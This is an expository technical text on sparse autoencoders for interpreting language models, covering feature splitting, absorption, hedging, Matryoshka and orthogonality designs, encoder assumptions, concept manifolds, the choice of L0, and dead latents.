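In feature splitting, one broad latent in a small SAE corresponds to several narrower latents in a larger one. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64 text, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary it became three latents, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. All three can be precise, so splitting isn't necessarily a defect, but it can be hard to tell whether a larger dictionary contains anything new or just divides the same features more finely.

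*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) tested whether larger SAEs capture information that smaller ones miss by moving latents from one SAE to another, a method called stitching. Eight of the paper's SAEs were trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small and had between 768 and 98,304 latents. If adding a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one lowers the reconstruction error, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacks. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had that information and now adds it twice. Latents tended to lower the error when their decoder directions had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every decoder direction in the smaller SAE.

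Both kinds were common. In the SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 latents of the smallest SAE. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE have a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's squared error is 3.29 on inputs where this latent fires and 2.70 on other inputs. The larger SAE's error rises much less, from 2.23 to 2.52, so a wider dictionary can capture features that a smaller one misses.

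Some of the remaining latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE at once, which splitting doesn't explain. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe any coloured shape, with two active at a time. Nine latents, one for each combination, need only one active at a time. Training for sparsity can therefore lead a large enough SAE to learn a "blue square" latent even if the network represents colour and shape separately, an effect called feature composition.

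Leask and colleagues looked for latents composed of simpler ones by training a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-SAE's latents also resembled those of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

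Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no unit has smaller parts. They advise choosing a width to suit the task, because small SAEs are incomplete and large ones are not atomic. The case against atomicity is weaker than the case against completeness, because the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The remaining 45% could include whatever makes the Einstein latent more than a sum of its parts. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* defends the idea of an atomic set. It reports that SAEs of increasing size, trained on two large embedding models, recover a growing set of stable features, including features at each level of a hierarchy. That is compatible with the stitching results if a wide dictionary contains the atomic features along with many composed ones, but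 then a researcher can't tell from width alone which latents are atomic.

### Absorption

Splitting can also leave the general latent in place but full of holes. Suppose a general feature is present on 20% of inputs, and a specific feature on 5%, always together with the general one. A clean dictionary has one latent for each. In the absorbed dictionary, the specific latent's decoder direction is the sum of both features' directions, and the general latent stays silent whenever the specific one fires:

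| Features present | Share of inputs | Clean dictionary | Absorbed dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80% | No latents active | No latents active |
| General only | 15% | General | General |
| General and specific | 5% | General and specific | Specific |
| Average number active | | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly. The absorbed one activates 0.20 latents per input on average instead of 0.25, so sparsity pressure pushes training toward it, even though its general latent fails to fire on a quarter of the inputs that contain the general feature.

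Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, prove this for an L1 penalty and perpendicular features of length 1. Let δ be the share of the general direction that the specific latent takes over, from 0 for a clean dictionary to 1 for full absorption. The average total activation of the two latents is

$$p_{\text{both}}\,(2 - \delta) + p_{\text{general only}}$$

In the example this is 0.05 × (2 − δ) + 0.15, which falls steadily from 0.25 to 0.20 as δ rises, so gradient descent can keep reducing it until absorption is complete. The proof lets the specific latent's decoder direction grow longer than 1. If the SAE fixes its length at 1, the latent has to fire at √2, and the total at full absorption is about 0.22, still below 0.25. In TopK designs, leaving out the general latent frees a place for another latent. A BatchTopK SAE trained on a toy version of the problem showed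 the same pattern.

Absorption can occur even when the hierarchy is imperfect. In another toy experiment, the specific feature appeared without the general one in 5% of its occurrences. When both were present, the general latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1.00, an effect called partial absorption.

Chanin and colleagues looked for evidence in language models using spelling, where the right answers are known. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts asking for the first letter of a word and trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to predict that letter from the model's activations. They then looked for matching latents in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind. In layer 3, one latent seemed to represent "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. It did not fire on "short", though the model could spell the word and the probe classified it correctly. A latent for variants of "short"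 fired instead.

The decoder direction of the "short" latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly on "short" as the main latent typically did on its own words, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Setting the "short" latent to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for the right letter, but had no significant effect once the probe's direction had been removed from the latent. This is good evidence that the latent had taken over information the model uses, and that the gap in the main latent's responses wasn't just due to an unlucky choice of label.

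*A is for Absorption* counts a case as absorption only if the probe detects the letter, none of the letter's main latents fire, and one other latent aligned with the probe has by far the largest effect when deleted. This strict test found absorption in every SAE examined, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. It probably undercounts absorption, because it misses general latents that fire weakly and cases where several latents share the absorbed direction. The deletion test also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because the model has already copied the letter to the end of the prompt by then. Karvonen and colleagues therefore replaced it with a measure of how much of the probe's direction each latent contributes.

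Spelling is an unusually strict hierarchy because the word "short" always starts with S. Many other pairs of concepts occur together less reliably, and the toy experiments suggest that their latents more often fire weakly than fail to fire.

### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

Making the SAE narrower reduces absorption but causes latents to mix correlated features. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained single-latent SAEs on data with two perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the latent learned one of them cleanly. Its direction tilted towards the second feature when that feature occurred only with the first, and away from it when the two tended not to occur together.

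A latent can mix two correlated features because doing so lowers the squared error. Suppose the first feature occurs alone on 30% of inputs and together with the second on 10%, each with length 1. A latent that points along the first feature misses the second on that 10%, for an average squared error of 0.10. Tilting the latent by about 17 degrees towards the second feature makes it slightly wrong on the 30% but much better on the 10%, and the average error falls to about 0.07. A stronger L1 penalty doesn't help here, because the tilted latent fires on the same inputs. It does help when the features' positive correlation is weak, because the tilted latent would then also fire on inputs that contain only the second feature.

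| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity pressure | Reconstruction error |
| Relation between the features | One occurs only with the other | Any correlation |
| Latents available | One for each feature | Too few |
| Effect on the weights | Encoder and decoder change differently | Encoder and decoder change alike |
| Effect of more width | Worse | Better |

To measure hedging in language models, the researchers trained an SAE on 250 million tokens, added 64 latents, and trained it on another 250 million. If an old latent's decoder direction had included part of a missing feature, that part should shrink once the feature gets its own latent. They measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones, relative to an SAE with the same extra training but no new latents, and subtracted the movement along random directions.

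On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was far higher at widths of 4,096 and below, and it was still above zero at 65,536, the largest width tested. A very low L0 also increased hedging in BatchTopK SAEs, but much less than a narrow width did. In one case, a single added latent learned to respond to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of the style-sheet direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute mainly used to link style sheets.

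So no width avoids both problems, and the designs below change the training objective instead.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train several dictionaries inside one another, like Russian dolls. With widths m₁ < m₂ < … < mₙ, the reconstruction loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{m_i} \rVert_2^2$$

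where x̂ with subscript mᵢ is the reconstruction from the first mᵢ latents alone. Their main SAEs had nested widths of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 latents contribute to all five reconstructions, so they do best by covering common, general features. The last latents contribute to only one and can specialise.

In the absorption example, suppose the general latent is in the innermost dictionary and the specific one is further out. If the general latent stops firing on the 5% of inputs with both features, the inner dictionary can't reconstruct the general direction on those inputs, because none of its other latents can compensate. Its average squared error rises by 0.05, which works against the gain in sparsity.

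On Gemma 2 2B at an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. It represented each first letter with one latent, while BatchTopK used three on average. However, it explained 70% of the variance rather than 72% and took about 50% longer to train. As width increased from about 4,000 to 16,000 and 65,000 latents, Matryoshka SAEs did as well or better on almost every test, while other designs often got worse.

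Matryoshka SAEs may not reduce absorption at every sparsity level. At k = 320, they had the most absorption of the four designs that Stępień and colleagues compared. Bussmann and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs had less absorption than other designs at L0s up to 320, but their dictionaries were four times as wide as those of Stępień and colleagues.

The inner dictionaries are narrow SAEs, so they also introduce an error called hedging. *Feature Hedging* shows this with one general feature and three specific ones that never occur without it. An ordinary SAE subtracts the specific features from the general latent's encoder direction (absorption), while training that latent only on the inner reconstruction adds them (hedging). When the inner loss had a weight of 0.25, the two errors roughly cancelled and the SAE recovered the features almost perfectly.

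The same idea worked fairly well on Gemma 2 2B. The researchers trained SAEs with five nested levels, giving each level a fixed fraction of the weight of the next larger one, and repeated every setting with ten random seeds. A fraction of about 0.75, which leaves the innermost level with 32% of the full weight, beat both ordinary SAEs and standard Matryoshka SAEs at isolating concepts, detecting them from a few latents and avoiding splits. Heavier inner levels did better on the test of removing a false cue, and the researchers could not explain why. They also found that a single weight can't always cancel both errors, because each group of features may need a different one.

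### Ordered and orthogonal latents

Nesting puts latents into a few large groups but doesn't fix their order within a group. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that it also doesn't guarantee the same useful features across training runs or sparsity levels. Shuffling the latents of an ordinary SAE leaves its loss unchanged, and some mixtures of features have nearly the same loss as the features themselves. To reduce the number of equally good dictionaries, *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) uses an ordered SAE, in which nested prefixes give each latent a definite place.

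The theoretical guarantee assumes that the features are sparse, that the solution is unique and that the imposed order is correct. If the order is wrong, the objective can suppress an equally valid dictionary. Training on many prefixes also takes more compute, and the results depend on how often each prefix is used. Even a perfectly repeatable ordered dictionary would not show that the network ranks its features that way, because the ordering could just be a useful convention.

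Another approach reduces absorption by keeping decoder directions apart. In the worked example, the absorbing latent points along the sum of two perpendicular directions, so its cosine similarity with the general latent is about 0.71, compared with 0 in a dictionary without absorption. *OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty on high cosine similarity between decoder directions. A dictionary with 65,536 latents has over two billion pairs, so the method compares latents only within chunks of the dictionary, and the computation grows in proportion to the width. *OrtSAE* reports 65% less absorption, 15% less composition and 9% more distinct features than traditional SAEs. Removal of false cues improved by 6%, and performance on other tasks stayed about the same.

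The weakness of such a penalty is that some features may really overlap. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) penalises the squared dot products of decoder directions in a TopK SAE, and any penalty of this kind pushes two directions apart whether their overlap comes from absorption or from the network itself. Two later designs try to be more selective:

- *MetaSAEs* (2026) trains a meta-SAE alongside the main one and penalises latents whose directions it can rebuild from a few parts. This targets composed latents like "blue square" without treating every pair of similar latents alike.
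- *C²R* (2026) uses decoder similarity to find redundant latents but scales the penalty by how strongly they activate, in order to protect rare features. Adding it to OrtSAE improved the results further, so the two penalties seem to correct partly different errors.

### What each encoder assumes about concepts

These designs change which dictionary training tends to produce, but the encoder also limits which concepts a latent can pick out. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) studies this limit through a latent's receptive field, the set of inputs on which it fires. ReLU and JumpReLU latents apply a threshold to a dot product, so each one's receptive field is everything on one side of a flat boundary.

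A single ReLU latent cannot isolate a concept that lies between others in the same direction. Suppose three concepts share a direction and differ only in strength, at 1, 2 and 3. A ReLU latent that fires at 2 must also fire at 1 or 3. TopK latents can have receptive fields with more flexible shapes, because whether one fires depends on the activations of the others. But TopK separates concepts mainly by angle, and its fixed number of active latents is suitable only if every concept needs the same number.

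| Encoder | Assumption about concepts | Concepts it handles badly |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | A flat boundary separates each concept from the rest | Concepts that lie between others |
| TopK | Concepts differ in angle and have equal dimension | Concepts with more dimensions than k |
| SpaDE | Concepts lie at a distance from one another | Concepts that are not separated by distance |

In SpaDE, the researchers' own design, each latent has a prototype, a point in activation space, and scores higher the closer the input is to it. The scores then pass through sparsemax, as in Wang and colleagues' attention encoder. Because the score depends on distance, a latent can fire when a feature has strength 2 but stay silent when it has strength 1 or 3.

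Hindupur and colleagues trained the four designs on clusters of points in a plane. ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 score of 1 for a cluster that a straight line could separate from the others, but never exceeded 0.5 for a cluster that no straight line could separate. TopK did somewhat poorly on both, and SpaDE scored 1 on both. A second dataset had five clusters in 128-dimensional space, whose points varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions respectively. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension, while the other designs used more latents for higher-dimensional clusters.

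Similar differences appeared in trained networks. On a small language model trained on an artificial grammar, SpaDE's best latents identified parts of speech perfectly, while those of ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower, and their scores peaked at a different L0 for each part of speech. On DINOv2, an image model, SpaDE had the most specialised latents for all ten classes of photograph, with perfect scores for a few, such as French horns and petrol pumps.

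These experiments show that the choice of encoder can hide a concept, but not how often this happens in a large language model. A flat boundary can separate clusters much more easily in thousands of dimensions than in two. The image SAEs had only 200 latents, all the concepts were mutually exclusive, and the researchers built SpaDE for the properties they tested. The comparison did not include BatchTopK, which lets the number of active latents vary between inputs. SpaDE can also specialise too far, dividing one concept into several smaller ones.

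### Concepts that form curves and surfaces

Some concepts don't have a natural set of separate values. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, examined concepts such as age, temperature and colour in Meta's open language model Llama 3.1 8B. The activations lay on smooth curves and surfaces, which they call manifolds. Days of the week formed a loop, and colours formed a bowl with hue running around it. Moving an activation gradually from Wednesday to Thursday changed the model's output smoothly, so the shape affects the model's behaviour.

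An SAE can represent a loop, such as the days of the week, in two ways. A small group of latents can span the plane that contains the loop, with their relative strengths giving the position on it. No single latent in the group then represents a particular day. Alternatively, each latent can cover one stretch of the loop, such as Wednesday, which Bhalla and colleagues call tiling. Tiled latents are easy to label, but tiling hides the fact that they belong to one object. Splitting can also continue indefinitely, because a wider dictionary can always cut a continuous curve into shorter pieces.

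To see which solution SAEs learn, the researchers built data from known manifolds in 128 dimensions and trained SAEs with 512 latents on it. Compact groups of latents captured the manifolds best when k was close to 4. With a smaller k, the SAE split each manifold across unrelated groups of latents. With a larger k, many redundant latents fired at each point and individual latents became less specific, which the researchers call dilution. SAEs trained on language models also tended to learn a mixture of spanning and tiling.

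This could also explain why some latents look unreliable. A latent that covers part of a curve may seem to have arbitrary gaps when its neighbours cover the rest, and two SAEs can divide the same curve at different places without either being wrong. It would then make more sense to interpret the latents that cover a curve as a group.

Bhalla and colleagues looked for such groups by recording which latents fire together more or less often than chance would predict. They fitted an Ising model, which gives each pair of latents a positive or negative coupling. Latents that jointly span a manifold have positive couplings, while latents that tile it have negative ones, because only one or a few fire at a time. On the synthetic data, the groups matched the true manifolds and reproduced their shapes, even when k was far from its best value. In the language model, the method recovered known manifolds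 and suggested new ones. Earlier work grouped latents by the similarity of their decoder directions, but this was not always enough to identify the groups. Bhalla and colleagues still consider grouping after training unreliable, because many latents respond to parts of more than one manifold.

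## What happens when the sparsity target is too low or too high?

Even a dictionary with a latent for every feature may be unable to use them all, because L0 limits how many latents are active on an average input. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, and that setting it too low or too high changes what the latents represent. Researchers have usually treated L0 as a free choice between a simpler description and a more accurate one.

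### Why too few active latents mix features

Suppose that half of the inputs contain only the feature f₁ and the other half contain both f₀ and f₁, which are perpendicular directions of length 1. The average input has 1.5 features, but the SAE may activate only one latent per input. If that latent points along f₁, it misses f₀ on half of the inputs. If it tilts towards f₀ by an angle θ, the mean squared error is

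$$E(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sin^2\theta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

where the two terms come from the inputs with f₁ alone and the inputs with both features. The error is lowest when tan 2θ = 2, which gives a tilt of about 32 degrees:

| Direction of the latent | Error on f₁ alone | Error on f₀ + f₁ | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along f₁ | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Tilted 32 degrees | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
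| Tilted 45 degrees | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |

Adding a second latent would not fix this if only one latent could fire at a time. The SAE could then reach zero error by pointing one latent along f₁ and the other halfway between f₀ and f₁. This is the absorption pattern, and no latent would represent f₀ by itself. Chanin and colleagues found that a dictionary with too few latents also mixes correlated features, but a low L0 can cause mixing even when the dictionary is wide enough.

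Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a general version for TopK SAEs. Take any number of perpendicular features, with a latent pointing exactly along each. Suppose k is so small that on some inputs latent i fires while feature j is present but latent j misses the cut. Now tilt latent i towards feature j by a tiny amount ε. On those inputs the squared error falls in proportion to ε. On all other inputs it rises at most in proportion to ε², which is far smaller. The slope of the average error is therefore negative:

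$$\left.\frac{dE}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0} = -2\,P(A)\;\mathbb{E}[\,m_i m_j \mid A\,] < 0$$

Here A is the event that latent j misses the cut in this way, and mᵢ and mⱼ are the strengths of the two features. A small change to the correct dictionary can therefore lower the loss, so it is not even a local minimum. Gradient descent will move away from it even if training starts there.

### Toy models with a known answer

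Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this with five perpendicular features, each present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. One feature, f₀, was positively correlated with the other four, which were otherwise uncorrelated. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features exactly. They then started a BatchTopK SAE at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8, which is possible because BatchTopK fixes only the average L0. Training moved the SAE away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each took on part of f₀ but no part of one another.

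When the correlation was negative, the four latents contained a negative amount of f₀, and when there was no correlation, they contained none. Negative mixing could be common in language because most topics rarely occur together. For example, a latent for French poetry might contain a small negative amount of Harry Potter, a combination with no sensible meaning.

The theorem does not explain all of this. Its slope is negative whenever two features sometimes occur together, so it predicts a tilt towards the missing feature even if the two are uncorrelated or negatively correlated. The theorem assumes that the encoder and decoder share their directions, and it leaves out the decoder's offset. The offset is probably the source of the difference, because it can add the average amount of f₀ to every reconstruction. A latent then only has to correct for how much its own feature's presence raises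 or lowers the chance of f₀, and that correction has the same sign as the correlation.

A larger test used 50 features with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. The SAE recovered every feature when its L0 was set to 11, but at 5 every latent was a mixture of features, and the latents for the most common features were the worst. To check that the loss favoured these mixtures, the researchers hand-built an SAE with the correct directions and the same L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE.

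### Too many active latents

A high L0 causes errors because several dictionaries can reconstruct the data equally well. Suppose two latents point along f₀ − 0.3f₁ and f₁ − 0.3f₀. Neither direction is correct, but 1.10 times the first plus 0.33 times the second gives f₀. If both latents may fire on an input with only one feature, the reconstruction is perfect and the loss does not favour the true directions.

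*L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, an earlier post on the same problem, shows that the damage grows as L0 rises above its true value. In a model with 20 features and a true L0 of 5, some latents were slightly wrong at an L0 of 6, and most were badly wrong at 8. Rare features were affected most when L0 was too high, and common ones when it was too low. In the 50-feature model, an SAE with an L0 of 18 still learned many latents correctly, so setting L0 too high did less harm than setting it too low.

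The post also describes a way to train without knowing the exact value. The method adds two reconstruction losses, one computed with four active latents and the other with eight. With equal weights, the latents still mixed features, but with 20 times as much weight on the eight-latent loss, the SAE recovered all 20 features. The four-latent loss rules out many of the wrong dictionaries that reconstruct equally well, and the eight-latent loss removes most of the incentive to mix features. For a real network, the designer would still have to guess one value below the true one and one above it, and find the right weight.

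### Changing L0 during training

Training also recovers more easily from an L0 that is too high than from one that is too low. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on the 50-feature data while moving L0 steadily to the correct value of 11 over the first 25,000 steps, then kept it there for another 5,000. An SAE that started at an L0 of 20 ended with the correct features, but one that started at 2 still had many wrong latents. This is probably because a low L0 rewards mixtures, and training gets stuck near them even after the limit is relaxed, whereas a high L0 only fails to penalise wrong directions, so they are easier to leave.

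A schedule should therefore lower L0 rather than raise it. Gradually strengthening a sparsity penalty does this, because the SAE starts with many active latents. Changing the target gradually can also help reconstruction. When Stępień and colleagues removed the gradual changes to k and to the sharpness of latent selection from SoftSAE, explained variance fell slightly. They did not check in that test whether the latents represented better features.

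JumpReLU SAEs partly avoided the problem in the toy model, where their L0 stayed near 11 over a wide range of penalty strengths λ. This is probably easier with toy data than with real data. A toy feature is nearly always either absent or clearly present, so a latent's threshold can move within the gap between the two without changing which inputs the latent fires on. If a language model has many weakly active features, there may be no such gap.

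### A diagnostic based on decoder similarity

Without ground truth, researchers need another sign that latents are mixtures. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{M(M-1)} \sum_{i<j} \big|\cos(d_i, d_j)\big|$$

If many latents absorb part of the same common feature, their directions become more alike. For example, if two latents should be perpendicular but each has a component of 0.3 along a third feature, their cosine similarity is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The measure takes absolute values, so mixing in a feature with a negative sign also raises it.

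In the 50-feature model, c_dec was lowest at the true L0. This remained roughly true when the features shared only 40 dimensions and therefore overlapped. An SAE with only 25 latents had its lowest c_dec near an L0 of 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features are present in an input on average. The correct L0 therefore depends on the dictionary's width. Even at its correct L0, the narrow SAE mixed in features for which it had no latents.

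Decoder similarity can have other causes. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) treats it as a measure of redundancy between latents. But isolated duplicates would barely affect c_dec. A dictionary with 32,768 latents has about 537 million pairs, so even if every latent had one exact duplicate, the average would rise by only about 0.00003. It rises substantially only when very many pairs are similar, as when a common feature leaks into much of the dictionary.

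A more serious limitation is that c_dec does not measure the encoder. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that a decoder direction can match a feature while the latent almost never fires for it, because other latents are selected instead. So c_dec can be low even when latents fire at the wrong times.

### Results on Gemma and Llama

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B at many values of L0. They compared c_dec with performance on more than 100 sparse probing tasks, which measure how well a simple classifier can detect a labelled concept from a few latents.

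In both models, c_dec rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and probing performance peaked near this elbow in the curve. At higher L0s, c_dec had a clear minimum in Llama, but in layer 5 of Gemma it stayed almost flat over a wide range that included its minimum. In layer 12 of Gemma, the minimum was at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU. JumpReLU also kept much more of its probing performance at high L0s than BatchTopK did.

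A likely explanation for JumpReLU's advantage is that one sparsity target can be too low for some latents and too high for others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured the dot products between inputs and decoder directions, which should mostly be near zero if the latents are clean. Most of the products were closer to zero at an L0 of 750 than at an L0 of 200, but a separate group of large products had appeared. They suspect that some latents had become cleaner while others had started to mix features. JumpReLU can adjust to this through its separate thresholds, which BatchTopK lacks.

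The researchers found that most of the public SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100, and concluded that commonly used SAEs are generally too sparse. Their conclusion is plausible but rough, because the surveyed SAEs cover different models and widths, and the correct L0 varies with both. The experiments covered only a few layers of two fairly small models.

The researchers recommend c_dec mainly for ruling out L0 values that are clearly too low, alongside other tests where those exist. They expect it to be most useful for models of biology or chemistry, which may lack labelled concepts to probe. An automatic search that lowers L0 during training until c_dec stops improving worked well in toy models but needed a lot of tuning on language models. Because c_dec responds slowly to changes in L0, the search can easily overshoot to an L0 so low that the damage is hard to reverse.

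Because nobody knows the true features of Gemma or Llama, the case for an L0 near 200 depends heavily on the probing results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found that a similar probing suite of 113 datasets was the most reliable of the SAE benchmarks tested. With five latents per probe, scoring the same SAE repeatedly gave nearly identical results, and an accuracy difference of 0.008 between two SAEs was large enough to be reliable. But the suite was poor at separating similar SAEs. With 16 latents per probe, the setting used for layer 12 of Gemma, a different one of four Matryoshka SAE variants scored best for each of three training seeds. The probing peak is therefore good evidence that an L0 of 20 is too low, but much weaker evidence that 200 is better than 150 or 250.

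The higher bias removal and isolation scores that Stępień and colleagues found at k = 320 are even weaker support for a high L0. Chanin found that scores on both tests can fall as an SAE trains, and recommends against using either.

### Does a real network have one true L0?

In toy data, the true L0 is the average number of features present in an input. A reader of *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* asked what the right target would be for a language model, which may have an enormous number of features, most of them very rare. The reply was that only a limited number should be active on any one input. That makes a finite L0 reasonable, but an SAE can represent only some of the features, so each SAE width would still have its own correct L0.

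Even when the average number of active latents is correct, TopK's fixed count will be wrong for many inputs because texts vary in complexity. *AdaptiveK* (2025) estimates a text's complexity from the model's activations and uses more latents for more complex texts.

SAEs recover features less cleanly on more realistic artificial data than in the toy models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on SynthSAEBench, which has 16,384 known features and a true L0 of 34. They tested L0s from 15 to 45, and none gave clean recovery, since raising L0 increased recall but reduced precision. They chose 25 as a good setting for most designs, which is below the true L0, as the narrow toy model would suggest. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect imperfect recovery, because its proofs guarantee that an SAE finds all the true features only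 when those features are extremely sparse. Setting L0 correctly can therefore remove one cause of feature mixing while leaving others in place.

The idea of a true L0 is harder to defend if features form curves and surfaces. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, describe SAEs as approximating curved surfaces with flat patches. The number of active latents would then depend on how the SAE divides the surface, as well as on the network. Nelson and colleagues argue that testing whether an SAE has recovered the true concepts requires access to those concepts. They prefer to ask whether repeated training gives the same dictionary and activations, and they prove that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable activations. For some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different latents.

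The best L0 may depend on the purpose too. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models, at L0s from about 50 to 820. They compared each SAE's automatic interpretation score with its usefulness for steering, which means adding a latent's decoder direction to the model's activations to change its output. At an L0 of 50, SAEs with better interpretation scores tended to steer better, with a rank correlation of 0.54. The correlation was 0.18 at 160 and −0.22 at 520. Each level had only 15 SAEs, and only the result at 50 was clearly different from zero, so the apparent reversal may be noise, but interpretation scores did not reliably predict steering at high L0s.

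Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a low L0 could explain why steering with SAEs often disappoints. If a latent mixes the features for dog, cat and bird, adding its direction pushes the model towards a token that is all three at once, which never occurred in training. Wang and colleagues' results do not test this explanation directly, because their correlations compare SAEs with about the same L0.

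### What plots of sparsity against reconstruction can show

Researchers usually compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction quality against L0 and choosing the design with the better curve. In the 50-feature model, this method would reject a perfect dictionary at every L0 below 11, because the hand-built SAE with the correct features reconstructed the data worse than the trained one. *The sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion* shows the extreme case of an L0 of 1, where the trained SAE had the lower error although its latents bore almost no relation to the true features.

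A design can achieve a better curve by mixing features or by choosing its latents more accurately, and the plot cannot distinguish between the two. In SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known, Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best explained variance of the designs tested but matched the true features poorly. As the features overlapped more, these SAEs' explained variance rose while their matches got worse. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed poorly but matched the features best.

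This also affects how to read the SAEBench rankings of Karvonen and colleagues. The designs differed most in fidelity at L0s below 100, where the newer results suggest all of them were too sparse. Around the estimated correct L0s, most had nearly the same fidelity. Even comparisons at the same L0 may favour one design, because the best L0 seems to be higher for JumpReLU than for BatchTopK. A fairer comparison would test each design over a range of L0s and judge it near its best L0, using a measure other than reconstruction.

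## Why do some latents never fire, and how much of this is fixed at initialisation?

A dictionary's width overstates its capacity if many of its latents are dead. In the largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained, about 65% were. Some latents stop firing during training. Others can't fire even before training starts, because of their random initial weights and the shape of the data.

The number of dead latents depends partly on the test for deadness. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) counts a latent as dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens. A latent that perfectly detects something occurring once in 10 million tokens on average would have a 37% chance of being counted as dead.

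### Why a dead latent stays dead

Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. For one input, and a latent j with encoder direction w_j and score s_j, the gradients of the reconstruction loss are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial d_j} = -2\,z_j\,(x - \hat{x}), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_j} = -2\,\sigma'(s_j)\,\big[d_j \cdot (x - \hat{x})\big]\,(x - b_{\text{dec}})$$

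If the latent does not fire, its activation z_j and the slope σ′ of the activation function are zero, so both gradients are zero. A latent that fires on one input in 10,000 still gets a small update from that input, but one that never fires keeps the same directions and encoder bias. It can start firing only if something else changes, such as the decoder bias b_dec, which all latents share and the encoder subtracts from every input. In a TopK SAE, it can also enter the top k if the scores of other latents fall.

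### The usual starting weights

Designers commonly initialise the decoder with random directions of length 1 and the encoder as the decoder's transpose, so each latent starts out reading and writing along the same direction, though the two can diverge during training. Gao and colleagues found that this initialisation substantially improved reconstruction on GPT-2 Small. A plausible reason is that a latent that writes along the direction it fires on reduces the error from the beginning. A latent that wrote in an unrelated direction would often increase the error, and training would push its score down.

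Bricken et al. and Gao et al. initialise the decoder bias to the geometric median of a sample of activations, the point with the smallest total distance to them. Other recipes start it at zero, and the choice can matter a great deal.

### Resampling and the auxiliary loss

Bricken and colleagues used resampling, which gives dead latents new weights at intervals during training and points them towards inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly. Gao and colleagues resampled four times when training their ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 Small and ended with few dead latents, although this doesn't show how many would have died without resampling.

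For their TopK SAEs, Gao and colleagues added an auxiliary loss that gives dead latents a separate task, reconstructing the error that the live latents leave behind:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \lVert (x - \hat{x}) - \hat{e} \rVert_2^2, \qquad \hat{e} = \sum_{j \in A} z_j\, d_j$$

Here A contains the dead latents with the highest scores on the input, typically 512 of them. The auxiliary loss typically has a weight of 1/32 and adds about 10% to the computation.

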